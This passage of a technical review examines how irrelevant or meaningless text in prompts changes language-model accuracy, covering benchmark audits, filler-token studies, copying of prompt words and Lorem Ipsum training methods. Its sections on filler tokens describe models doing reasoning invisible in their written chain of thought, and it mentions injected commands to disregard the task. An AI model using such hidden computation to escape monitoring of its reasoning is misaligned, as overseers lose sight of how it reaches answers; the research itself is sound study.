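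Two of the open models were also tested on GSM8K and HumanEval. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. The original scores are suspiciously low, because Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller and older model, scored 63.5% on GSM8K in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Wrongly formatted answers may again be the reason.

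On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced both models' scores to below 2%. The models copied the split words into their programs, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", which made the code unusable. Padding lowered the scores less, by 6.5 and 10.8 points.

### Hard questions and sensitive questions

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard, or because the prompt happened to have a certain form. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the share of prompt versions with which the model answers a given question correctly. The variance of Y, a measure of how much the results vary, then splits into two parts:

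Variance of Y = (variance of p across questions) + (average of p(1 − p) over questions)

The first part is large when the model gets some questions right with every prompt and others wrong with every prompt. The second part is large when it gets the same question right with some prompts and wrong with others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Here is a small made-up example with four questions and four versions of each.

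| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall accuracy is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The prompt part is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. The question part is the average squared distance of p from 0.5, which is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125 / 0.25, or 50%. Every version of the prompt has the same accuracy, so comparing averages would show no effect.

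In *Brittlebench*, differences between prompt versions accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Because each version was run only once, these shares are upper limits and can be far too high. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have an expected brittleness score of about 93% with 15 versions of each question, even though no version had any effect.

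A high brittleness score also doesn't mean that many answers change. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right with half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 99% and its brittleness score is about 51%, almost the same as in the table above, where half of the questions were unstable. This happens because the score is a share of the total variation, which is small for a very accurate model.

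The prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA but not on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know the material in MMLU and GPQA about equally well, so sensitivity to prompts explains more of the remaining differences. Guessing may also contribute on GPQA, because a guess can easily change from one version of the prompt to the next.

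### Do small changes alter the rankings?

A single change to the prompts altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Two equally accurate models may swap places by chance, and the team did not measure how often the order would change if they reran the original prompts.

The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, gives a better idea of how much the order changed. If two neighbours among six models swap places, the correlation falls to 0.94. If the first and second, the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth all swap, it falls to 0.83. In *Brittlebench*, the average correlation was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, 0.82 with a persona, 0.80 with an emotional phrase, 0.67 with quotation marks and 0.63 with line breaks. Padding therefore often caused more than a swap between neighbours,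 although unreadable answers could also have contributed.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier audits comes from how researchers score answers. Some scoring programs accept an answer only if it has the expected wording or format. Others ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it gives the options. Both methods can mark a model wrong when a person reading its reply would mark it right.

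The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the replies in the usual way, then had a second language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC school science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 2.5 points, so this figure must be a mistake.)

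Rankings also became steadier with the judge. The average rank correlation of four open models on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 with the usual scoring to 0.92. The judge made almost no difference on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the usual program already recognised different ways of writing the same answer.

This criticism applies to the early results on formatting, because Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the answer options. They also checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, and found even larger gaps between formats. That method is just as strict about wording, so the criticism applies to it too.

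The criticism may also apply to *Brittlebench*. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which the program could not find an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, typos, missing words and extra spaces then lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The separate analysis probably also gave more weight to the larger benchmarks, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. It helped much more against pseudo-words, perhaps because pseudo-words, unlike typos, leave the question intact for the model to reason about.

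Better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 prompt versions or wrong with all of them. The team takes this as evidence that the versions hardly matter, but it also means that 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, got both right and wrong answers. The team set the models to pick the most likely token at each step, so sampling can't explain much of this. The results show that average accuracy is steadier than earlier audits suggested, but they don't show the same for individual answers.

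### Does robustness come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become more consistent as they master a task, which is another reason to worry less about prompt sensitivity. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the solved examples and the temperature. Some configurations also added noise. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

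A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in its robustness. On IMDB, where models judge whether film reviews are positive, they scored 95% to 97% and were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. The team compared this with errors falling at random across questions and configurations, in which case a model that is right 96% of the time would get all 24 answers right only about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

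That comparison is too easy to beat. If a few reviews are hard and the rest are easy, the errors will fall on the same reviews each time, and the model will look consistent even if it isn't especially resistant to prompt changes. The 92.4% also combines easy and hard datasets, so it mainly shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks and is less useful for judging which of two similarly accurate models is more robust. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. The study tested only classification tasks and included no commercial models.

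Romanou and colleagues conclude that larger and better models remain sensitive to prompts. Their strongest evidence comes from typos and missing words, which can remove information that a reader would use. The evidence from irrelevant additions is weaker, since no padding, persona or emotional phrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by more than 1.9 points.

The three positions are compatible if each is stated narrowly. Strict scoring exaggerated prompt sensitivity in many of the early results, and models do answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones. But good models still lose accuracy when a question contains typos, and some of their answers to hard questions change when only the instructions change. *Brittlebench* and *Flaw or Artifact?* also agree on rewording, which hardly changed average accuracy for any model except GPT-5.

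The stronger versions of these positions conflict with the evidence. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it will improve as performance does. But the two gpt-oss models show that accuracy is not a reliable substitute for testing robustness directly. People also tend to use models for tasks the models have not yet mastered, where answers are least stable.

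### Adding more and more irrelevant text

Most audits make each change at only one strength, so they can't show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made changes at five strengths to 100 GSM8K problems, producing 4,473 altered problems. Of the seven kinds of change, the two most relevant here were adding irrelevant sentences on a plausible topic and padding the problem with related but inessential material.

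The table shows accuracy in percent for the four models in the study. In every column except the first, problems count for more when more of their text was changed. For example, a problem with 40% of its text changed has four times the weight of one with 10% changed.

| Model | Original problems | Irrelevant sentences | Related padding | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
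| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

Golsefid also looked for a collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its original value. GPT-4o mini reached it at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding. The other three models never reached it with either kind of text. They include Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at arithmetic, so a model's general ability does not predict how well it ignores extra sentences. Format may also have affected these results, because the scoring program used the last number in a reply if it found no answer in the requested form.

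Accuracy collapsed for all four models when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a command to disregard the task. Such commands tell the model to do something else, so they are not irrelevant in the sense used here. Across all seven kinds of change, accuracy at the study's highest level fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These losses also have little to do with irrelevant text, because that level included questions with an impossible premise. The right response was to point out the problem, which the three commercial models did only 7% or 8% of the time.

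### Right once and right every time

*Brittlebench* used models that companies have since replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on consistency, but not on irrelevant text. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

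The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a family, the same models averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

Much of that gap comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get all four right about 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The lower score therefore does not show that the variants confused the models, but it still matters to anyone who needs every step of an automated process to succeed.

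The questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy questions, because the team kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less informative about text.

Models can also give consistent answers that are wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* describes a graduate economics exam in which models answered each question five times. Adding a red herring lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, but consistency barely changed, from 0.860 to 0.867 on a scale where 1 means the same final answer every time. A user who checked a wrong answer by asking again would therefore often have received the same one.

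## Studies of what meaningless tokens do inside a model

Audits measure how much adding text to a prompt changes a model's score, but they don't explain why. With open models, researchers can also read the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, alter some of them, and check whether the answer changes. These studies give good evidence that some models use meaningless tokens placed after a question to work on the question. They explain much less about pseudo-words placed before a question, which can't help in that way.

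### How an added token can reach the answer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). Each layer first uses attention to mix information between tokens, then processes each token's list separately. The numbers the model computes for a prompt are called its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the most recent token's list to score every possible next token.

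Attention gives each available token a score, s, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

Weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The model then adds up information from all these tokens in proportion to their weights. An extra token takes some weight even if its score is low. Suppose the original tokens contribute 9 to the sum at the bottom of the formula and 50 added slashes contribute 0.02 each. The slashes raise the sum from 9 to 10, so they take 10% of the weight.

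Added text can affect the answer in at least three ways:

- **Mixing.** Attention blends information from the added tokens into the lists of later tokens and leaves less weight for everything else.
- **Position.** Models keep track of where each token stands, and added text moves parts of the prompt further apart.
- **Extra computation.** The model computes a new list for every added token in every layer, and these lists can hold partial results.

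Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Text before the question can therefore change how the model represents every word of the question, but the model can't use that text for computation about the question, because its tokens can't attend to the question. The model can use text after the question for such computation, without changing how it represents the question itself.

### Slashes before a mathematics problem

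In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a run of slashes between the system prompt and the question. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and AIME 2024 without the slashes, in percent, and the change with them, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, as does AIME25. Each score is the average of five runs.

| Model | MATH500: without slashes | MATH500: change | AIME 2024: without slashes | AIME 2024: change |
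|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 | +2.0 | 14.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 | +2.3 | 23.1 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | +0.4 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 39.5 | +2.6 | 7.8 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 | +0.3 | 7.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.3 | +0.4 | 17.6 | +5.2 |

All 12 scores rose, but the effect depends on the length of the run, and the team had many lengths to choose from. On MATH500, they inserted up to 70 tokens. Short runs raised accuracy by amounts that varied from length to length, and long runs lowered it sharply. When they compared slashes with question marks, they reported only the best-performing length of each, measured on the same questions.

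Choosing the best length favours lucky results, as a prompt search does. Suppose the slashes do nothing and a model has an even chance of answering correctly on a quarter of the MATH500 questions. The average of five runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the best of ten lengths would score about 0.8 points too high. Luck of that size could explain the three gains of 0.3 or 0.4 points but not those of 2.0 to 2.6. A given length may also have real effects on individual questions that happen to add up to a gain on this benchmark but would not on another, and repeated runs can't remove that kind of luck. On AIME 2024, the largest gain, 5.2 points, is about eight more correct answers out of 150.

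Other results in the paper also make the smaller gains doubtful. Slashes raised Llama's accuracy on MATH500 by 0.3 points in the main results, but its accuracy without slashes is 41.8% in one table, 43.0% in another and 35.4% in a third. On AIME 2024, slashes raised Llama's score from 7.9% to 9.9% in the main results but lowered it from 11.1% to 7.8% in the comparison with question marks. Even at their best length, question marks lowered the MATH500 scores of three of the six models.

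Accuracy rose with short runs of meaningless tokens of several lengths, not just one, which is the best sign that the effect is real. A test on held-out data could confirm it.

The position of the slashes affected accuracy more than their presence. One model's accuracy on MATH500 was 72.4% without slashes, 75.0% with slashes after the system prompt, 69.6% with slashes before it, and 51.2% with slashes at a random place in the input. When the slashes came at the end of the prompt, the model wrote more slashes instead of an answer, and accuracy fell to zero.

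### The claimed shift in the first layer

Shi, Wan and colleagues trace the gains to the first layer. As in the example above, slashes take some of the attention from the original tokens and add something of their own:

New attention output = λ × old attention output + b

Here λ is the share of the weight that the original tokens keep (0.9 in the example), and b is what the slashes contribute. Since all the slashes carry nearly the same information, b shifts each token slightly in roughly the same direction. A random sentence adds varied information that the layer can't easily absorb. The team found that repeating the word "he" 55 times helps, but adding random sentences doesn't.

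According to this explanation, the changes to λ and b increase the variance of the inputs to the layer's activation function, a curve that shrinks values near zero. More varied inputs produce more varied outputs with a higher average. For a common activation function called SiLU, inputs of −0.5 and 0.5 give outputs that average 0.06, while inputs of −1 and 1 give outputs that average 0.23. Fewer outputs are then close to zero, which may strengthen the model's representation of digits, operators and conjunctions. On MATH500, these tokens had more near-zero activations than other tokens.

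The mathematics for the first step is weak. If λ changes by Δλ, the paper gives the change in the variance of an input z as

Change in variance ≈ 2 × Cov(z, g) × Δλ + Var(g) × (Δλ)²

where g is the rate at which z changes with λ. The second term is always positive, but the first can be negative and larger. Take z = r + λa, where r and a are independent and each has a variance of 1. When λ falls from 1 to 0.9, the variance of z falls from 2 to 1.81. This example leaves out a normalisation step in the real layer, but the paper's own condition for an increase has the same problem. In the example it would require λ to change by more than 2, and λ can only fall from 1 towards 0.

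The argument about b is also doubtful. The proof treats b as random noise with an average of zero, but elsewhere the paper describes it as a nearly uniform shift, and adding the same number to every value does not change the variance.

The team also measured the shift, so the evidence for it does not depend on this proof. In three models, the change described by the equation left fewer first-layer activations near zero and more with large values. It remains uncertain whether the shift causes the higher scores.

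### ARM, a method that imitates the slashes

To test this, the team built the Activation Redistribution Module (ARM), which changes the first layer's activations directly, without slashes or training. It works in four steps:

1. ARM measures the typical spread of the activation function's outputs and multiplies it by a chosen factor, c, to define a range around zero.
2. It counts the share of outputs within that range, with upper and lower limits on how many it may change.
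3. It adds a random positive number to each selected positive output and a random negative number to each selected negative one. A second setting, p₁, limits the size of the positive numbers.
4. The model continues as usual with the new values.

The team tested ARM with seven models on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, and no score fell. The largest gain was on AIME25, where Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 10.0% to 23.3%, or from three correct answers out of 30 to seven. On MATH500, no model gained more than 3.2 points.

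The absence of losses is weaker evidence for ARM than it looks, because the team chose c and p₁ separately for each model and benchmark. Where ARM didn't improve a score, the team listed no settings and repeated the baseline score in the table. With enough settings to try, even random changes to the activations would sometimes raise the score on a benchmark of 30 problems. When the team tested different settings on MATH500, poor choices lowered accuracy. ARM made little difference on tests of factual knowledge and common sense, and Llama lost 2 points on OpenBookQA.

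ARM and slashes produced similar gains in the two models used to compare them. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.0% with slashes and 73.4% with ARM, while Llama scored 44.9% and 45.8%. But two changes can raise a score by similar amounts for different reasons. A stricter test would keep the slashes and reset the first layer's activations to their values without slashes. If the gain disappeared, the shift in activations would be its cause.

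### Filler tokens as extra computation

Most research on filler tokens puts them after the question, where they could let the model do more computation before it answers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that this is possible in principle. They trained a tiny model (34 million parameters, four layers) to decide whether a list contains three items whose sum ends in zero in each digit position, with each position added separately. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three items add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1) and so do their second digits (5 + 2 + 3). On lists of 12 items, the model got 100% right with dots before the answer and 66% without them, which is close to guessing.

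The dots help because the model can do the work in parallel. Each dot's list of numbers can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes it. Dots don't help in the same way with a long chain of steps, because they all pass through the same few layers. When a model writes out its reasoning, each result becomes a new token that goes through every layer again.

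The small model learned to use filler dots only from examples that listed the sums of all the pairs. Training on dots alone, or on more natural step-by-step solutions, did not work. Pfau and colleagues also cite tests in which fillers did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

Newer models answer more accurately with filler text, even without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 answered competition math problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a count such as "1 2 3" came before the answer.

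*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* covers 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, from digits of pi to names of animals. The models had to answer immediately, after ten solved examples that contained the same filler. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 problems of each kind, without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Nested arithmetic: no filler | With filler | Four-digit multiplication: no filler | With filler |
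|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Differences of up to about four points may be chance, so GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 show no clear effect. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but it often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to. The experimenters discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably the easier ones.

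The kind of filler mattered most for Qwen3.5-397B. It got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right without filler and 1.5 points more with Fibonacci numbers. With the names of animals or fruits, its accuracy fell to about zero. It also wrote very long answers instead of short ones, so the drop does not necessarily mean it had lost the ability to multiply. Replacing a quarter of the Fibonacci numbers with animals was enough to have this effect. The setup also affected the scores, since the same model reached 99.3% without filler through an online service.

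### Finding the partial results

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model works on the problem while it processes the filler, which a higher score alone doesn't prove. The study looked for this work inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On chains of simple equations, fillers raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and the alphabet helped about equally on a simpler task, but putting the numbers or letters in random order reduced the benefit.

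The team read the models' activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to find which token the activations there most resemble. Some questions required adding two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

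To check that the answer depended on these partial results, the team took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the activations at 100 dots from the model's run on the first question into its run on the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. The activations at the dots must therefore have carried information that affected the model's answer.

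Attention changed in the same direction. In one of DeepSeek's middle layers, 15.8% of the attention from the answer position went to the question when the prompt had no dots, compared with 3% to 4% when it had them. With 100 dots, 18% went to the dots, which themselves attended to the question.

If this explanation is right, fillers before the question shouldn't help, as someone pointed out in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from such fillers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% on multiplication without filler, 73.4% with the word "pause" repeated before the question, and 80.7% with it repeated after.

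Work on the question at the filler tokens can't explain one of the gains. Qwen3-235B, with no solved examples, got 57.3% of the multiplication problems right without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. It still got 60.7% when the experimenters prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. This gain is much smaller than the gains on equations.

### Models favour tokens they have already seen

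A different explanation for wrong answers is that models tend to repeat what is in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes and measured the probability that the model would answer "Promotion". Words in the prompt often became 10 to 100 times more probable, whether or not they were related to the question. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

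The increase in probability doesn't make these words likely to be the model's top choice, because they usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In a test on capital cities, a distracting sentence raised the wrong city's average rank from about 1,757th to 38th, but the correct city always ranked first. The correct city's average lead over the wrong one fell from 10.8 to 7.7 on the model's scoring scale, which still made it about 2,200 times as probable.

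Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and some of them appear to do the copying. When Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the wrong city's average rank with the distracting sentence present fell back to about 1,290th. They found different sets of heads for different kinds of fact. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found that these sets overlap and that intervening on one shared set of 80 heads reduced copying about as well as using sets tailored to each kind.

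*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how the effect changes with model size in one family of models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost to a random word's score grew from 0.82 to 1.97, while the boost to a false answer shrank from 9.69 to 2.30. This suggests that larger models copied random words more but were less influenced by false statements. The experiment used older models and measured scores for single words rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that current large models make more mistakes after irrelevant text.

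Copying fits some results in earlier sections well. Statements that gave the river a different secret code ruined retrieval, and wrong answers in comments led models to mispredict what a program would print.

Copying alone doesn't explain the effect of the pseudo-words. When GPT-5.4 switched its answer from Liverpool to Napoli, the text before the question was random letters and named neither club. If the model had given Liverpool a probability of 60% and Napoli 30%, making "xorvi" more probable would lower both figures slightly but leave Liverpool twice as likely as Napoli. A fragment of the nonsense might match one of the option letters, but that would favour the same letter on every question. The pseudo-words must also have changed how the model processed the question.

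### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that fits | Result that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Text before the question changes answers, and its content matters | Pseudo-words and web pages affected different questions | Dots after the question raised accuracy |
| Position | All text of the same length has the same effect | Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy even when a mask hid the filler | Animals and Fibonacci numbers had opposite effects |
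| Extra computation | Meaningless text helps, but only after the question | Copied dots carried over one question's answer to another | Slashes before the question appeared to help |
| Copying | Wrong answers repeat something in the prompt | False codes for the river ruined retrieval | Pseudo-words led to "Napoli" |
| A change in how the model responds | The length or format of the reply changes | Shakespeare's plays shortened the reasoning | GPT-5.5's reasoning kept its length, but some answers changed |

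No single explanation covers all the results, and several could apply at once. Mixing is the most plausible cause of the changes from pseudo-words, because it applies to text before the question and can push an uncertain answer in either direction. It would also explain why a little written reasoning removes much of the harm, since the model can then correct a disturbed first guess. But nobody has traced how a pseudo-word changes an answer, as Brauer and colleagues did for dots. Lee and colleagues found only a correlation between wrong answers and higher attention to distractors.

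An experiment on an open model could test whether meaningless tokens change answers through attention or by shifting the question's position. The experimenter would put ten tokens of pseudo-words before each question and block all later tokens from attending to them, while leaving the position numbers unchanged. If the answers to the same questions still changed, position would be the cause. If the answers went back to normal, the effect must pass through attention, and the experimenter could check whether the wrong answers given without the block contained copied fragments of the nonsense. Ten tokens were enough to disturb GPT-5.4, and using so few would largely avoid Liu's objection that masking long filler leaves an unnatural gap in the position numbers.

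To test why fillers after the question help DeepSeek V3, researchers could block the dots from attending to the question and repeat the equations. If accuracy fell from 61% back to about 31%, the whole gain would depend on the model processing the question at the dots. Any remaining gain would need another explanation, as the gain in Qwen3-235B does.

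## Training experiments with nonsense and noise

Meaningless text before a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. This is a nuisance for users but can be useful in training, because a model that learns from its own correct answers must first produce some. In 2026, researchers reported that placeholder text helped small models find correct answers to mathematics problems they kept getting wrong. The evidence for this is fairly good, but part of the reported gain in final accuracy came from other changes to the training.

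### Learning from a group of answers

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model answers a problem, a program compares the answer with the key, and training makes successful answers more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, often eight. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The program then works out an advantage for each answer:

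Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
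| 8 | 0 | (none) |

If all eight answers are wrong, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0. The formula then gives 0/0, which the software treats as 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one problem. Five ran out of space and three used a faulty method, but GRPO gave all eight an advantage of zero.

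This happens most often on hard questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that all eight attempts fail as (1 − p)⁸, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. That is 66% for a question the model gets right one time in 20, and 92% for one it gets right one time in 100.

The obvious remedy is to retry the questions the model fails. With 24 more attempts, it has a 21% chance of solving the one-in-100 question at least once. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that retrying failed questions with the same prompt is equivalent to giving hard questions more weight in training. Retrying doesn't raise the model's chance of success on each attempt, so a different prompt is worthwhile only if it does better than retrying with the same one.

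### How LoPE works

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonsense Helps*, change the prompt by adding Lorem Ipsum, the pseudo-Latin that designers use to fill a page before the real text is ready. Their method, Lorem Perturbation for Exploration (LoPE), has five steps:

1. The model answers a question eight times with the plain prompt. If any answer is right, training goes on as usual.
2. If all eight are wrong, a program draws words at random from a list of 63 to make 100 to 300 tokens of Lorem Ipsum, and puts them before the prompt.
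3. The model answers the question 24 more times.
4. The program swaps right answers from the new set for wrong ones in the original group. It swaps at most seven, so that at least one wrong answer remains for contrast.
5. The model trains on the mixed group as if every answer had been a response to the plain prompt.

The last step needs a correction, because the model might have been unlikely to write the new answers without the Lorem Ipsum. For each token, the program computes a ratio:

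Ratio = probability of the token after the plain prompt / probability of the token after the Lorem Ipsum prompt

The ratio is a token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. If a token had a probability of 0.30 with the nonsense in the prompt and has 0.06 without it, the ratio is 0.2 and the token has a fifth of the usual influence on training.

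But this gives the least influence to the steps that the model would rarely take on its own, which are the ones worth learning. The team therefore added two changes, together called training signal shaping. The first replaces the ratio r with r / (r + 0.1), so a token with a ratio of 0.01 has as much influence as one with a ratio of 1, instead of a hundredth as much. The second calculates the advantage from all 32 answers instead of the eight in the mixed group. If only one of the 32 is right, that answer's advantage rises from 2.65 to 5.57.

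### Does the nonsense find new answers?

In a pilot experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base failed all eight attempts at 352 of 500 mathematics problems. The team then gave it eight more attempts at each of those problems with the plain prompt, eight at a higher temperature, and eight with Lorem Ipsum added to the prompt. It solved 50 of the problems only with Lorem Ipsum.

That number is less impressive than it seems, since any new set of attempts will solve some problems that other sets miss. If each of the three methods had a one-in-three chance of solving any given problem, each would be the only one to solve about 352 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 52 problems. A one-in-three chance gives the highest figure, and at one in ten it would be about 29.

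The training runs provide better evidence. The team compared 24 retries with Lorem Ipsum to 24 plain retries. The share of right answers was about the same, but with Lorem Ipsum the model solved more of the questions at least once. This was true of all three models the team trained. The right answers were evidently spread over more questions. Six right answers to one question and none to another give the same average as four and two, but in the second case the model can learn from both questions. The comparison is imperfect because the models in different runs gradually diverge and so retry different questions.

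### How much does it raise final accuracy?

Huang and colleagues report average gains over ordinary GRPO of 2.79, 4.62 and 6.20 points on five mathematics tests (MATH500, GSM8K, AIME 2024, AIME25 and AMC, another school competition). These gains include the effect of training signal shaping. The table shows the effect of each part separately, in percentage points relative to ordinary GRPO.

| Model | Plain retries | Lorem Ipsum retries | Lorem Ipsum retries with shaping |
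|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +1.13 | +2.76 | +2.79 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Below 0 | +3.47 | +4.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 0 | About 0 | +6.20 |

Comparing the first two columns of results is the fairest test of the nonsense text, because both methods use the same number of attempts and leave out a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. For the smallest model, Lorem Ipsum is 1.63 points better than plain retries, but luck in the test answers alone could shift that gap by about a point. The strongest evidence that Lorem Ipsum helps comes from the 4B model, where the gap is more than 3.47 points.

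For the 7B model, Lorem Ipsum made almost no difference until the team added shaping. Shaping may have helped only because Lorem Ipsum had produced rare successes for it to amplify, but plain retries also produce some. The team's baselines did not include plain retries with shaping, so the results don't show that Lorem Ipsum caused the largest headline gain.

Nearly half of the 4B model's 4.62-point gain comes from one small test, the AMC. *Lorem Ipsum Makes LLMs Smarter. No, Seriously* (ww-w.ai, 2026) reports that the model's AMC score rose from 47.76% to 58.21%, which is consistent with 14 more correct answers on a test of 134 questions.

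The added text also ended with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, because without it the model sometimes produced random symbols. The instruction to reason step by step is relevant text by the definition used here. Adding the same instruction without the Latin would show whether the Latin is needed.

### The trouble with Qwen models

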